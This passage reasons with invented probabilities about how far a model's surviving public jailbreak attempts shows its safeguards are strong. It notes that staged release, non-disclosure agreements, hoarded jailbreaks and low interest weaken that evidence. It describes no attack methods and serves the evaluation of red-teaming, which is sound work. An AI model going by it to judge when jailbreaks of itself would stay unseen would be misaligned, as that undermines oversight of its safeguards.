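In the invented example where outsiders break 99% of weak models and 90% of strong ones within 48 hours, a model that survived that long would be reassuring. The chance that its safeguards were weak would fall from 20% to about 2%. In this example, survival is much stronger evidence about a model's safeguards than a break.

That holds only if many people try and report what they find. Suppose a staged release keeps most attackers away, so that outsiders publicly break just 30% of weak models and 25% of strong ones in the same period. The absence of a public break then lowers the chance that a model is weak only from 20% to 19%. Non-disclosure agreements have a similar effect because they keep discovered jailbreaks from the public. So do attackers hoarding jailbreaks and a lack of interest in a model that few people use.

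A developer can rule out lack of interest by publishing how many hours people spent trying to break the model, as Anthropic did for its first bounty. It can also publish how many jailbreaks it received in confidence, which would show some of those the public hasn't seen, but neither figure would reveal the ones attackers keep to themselves.
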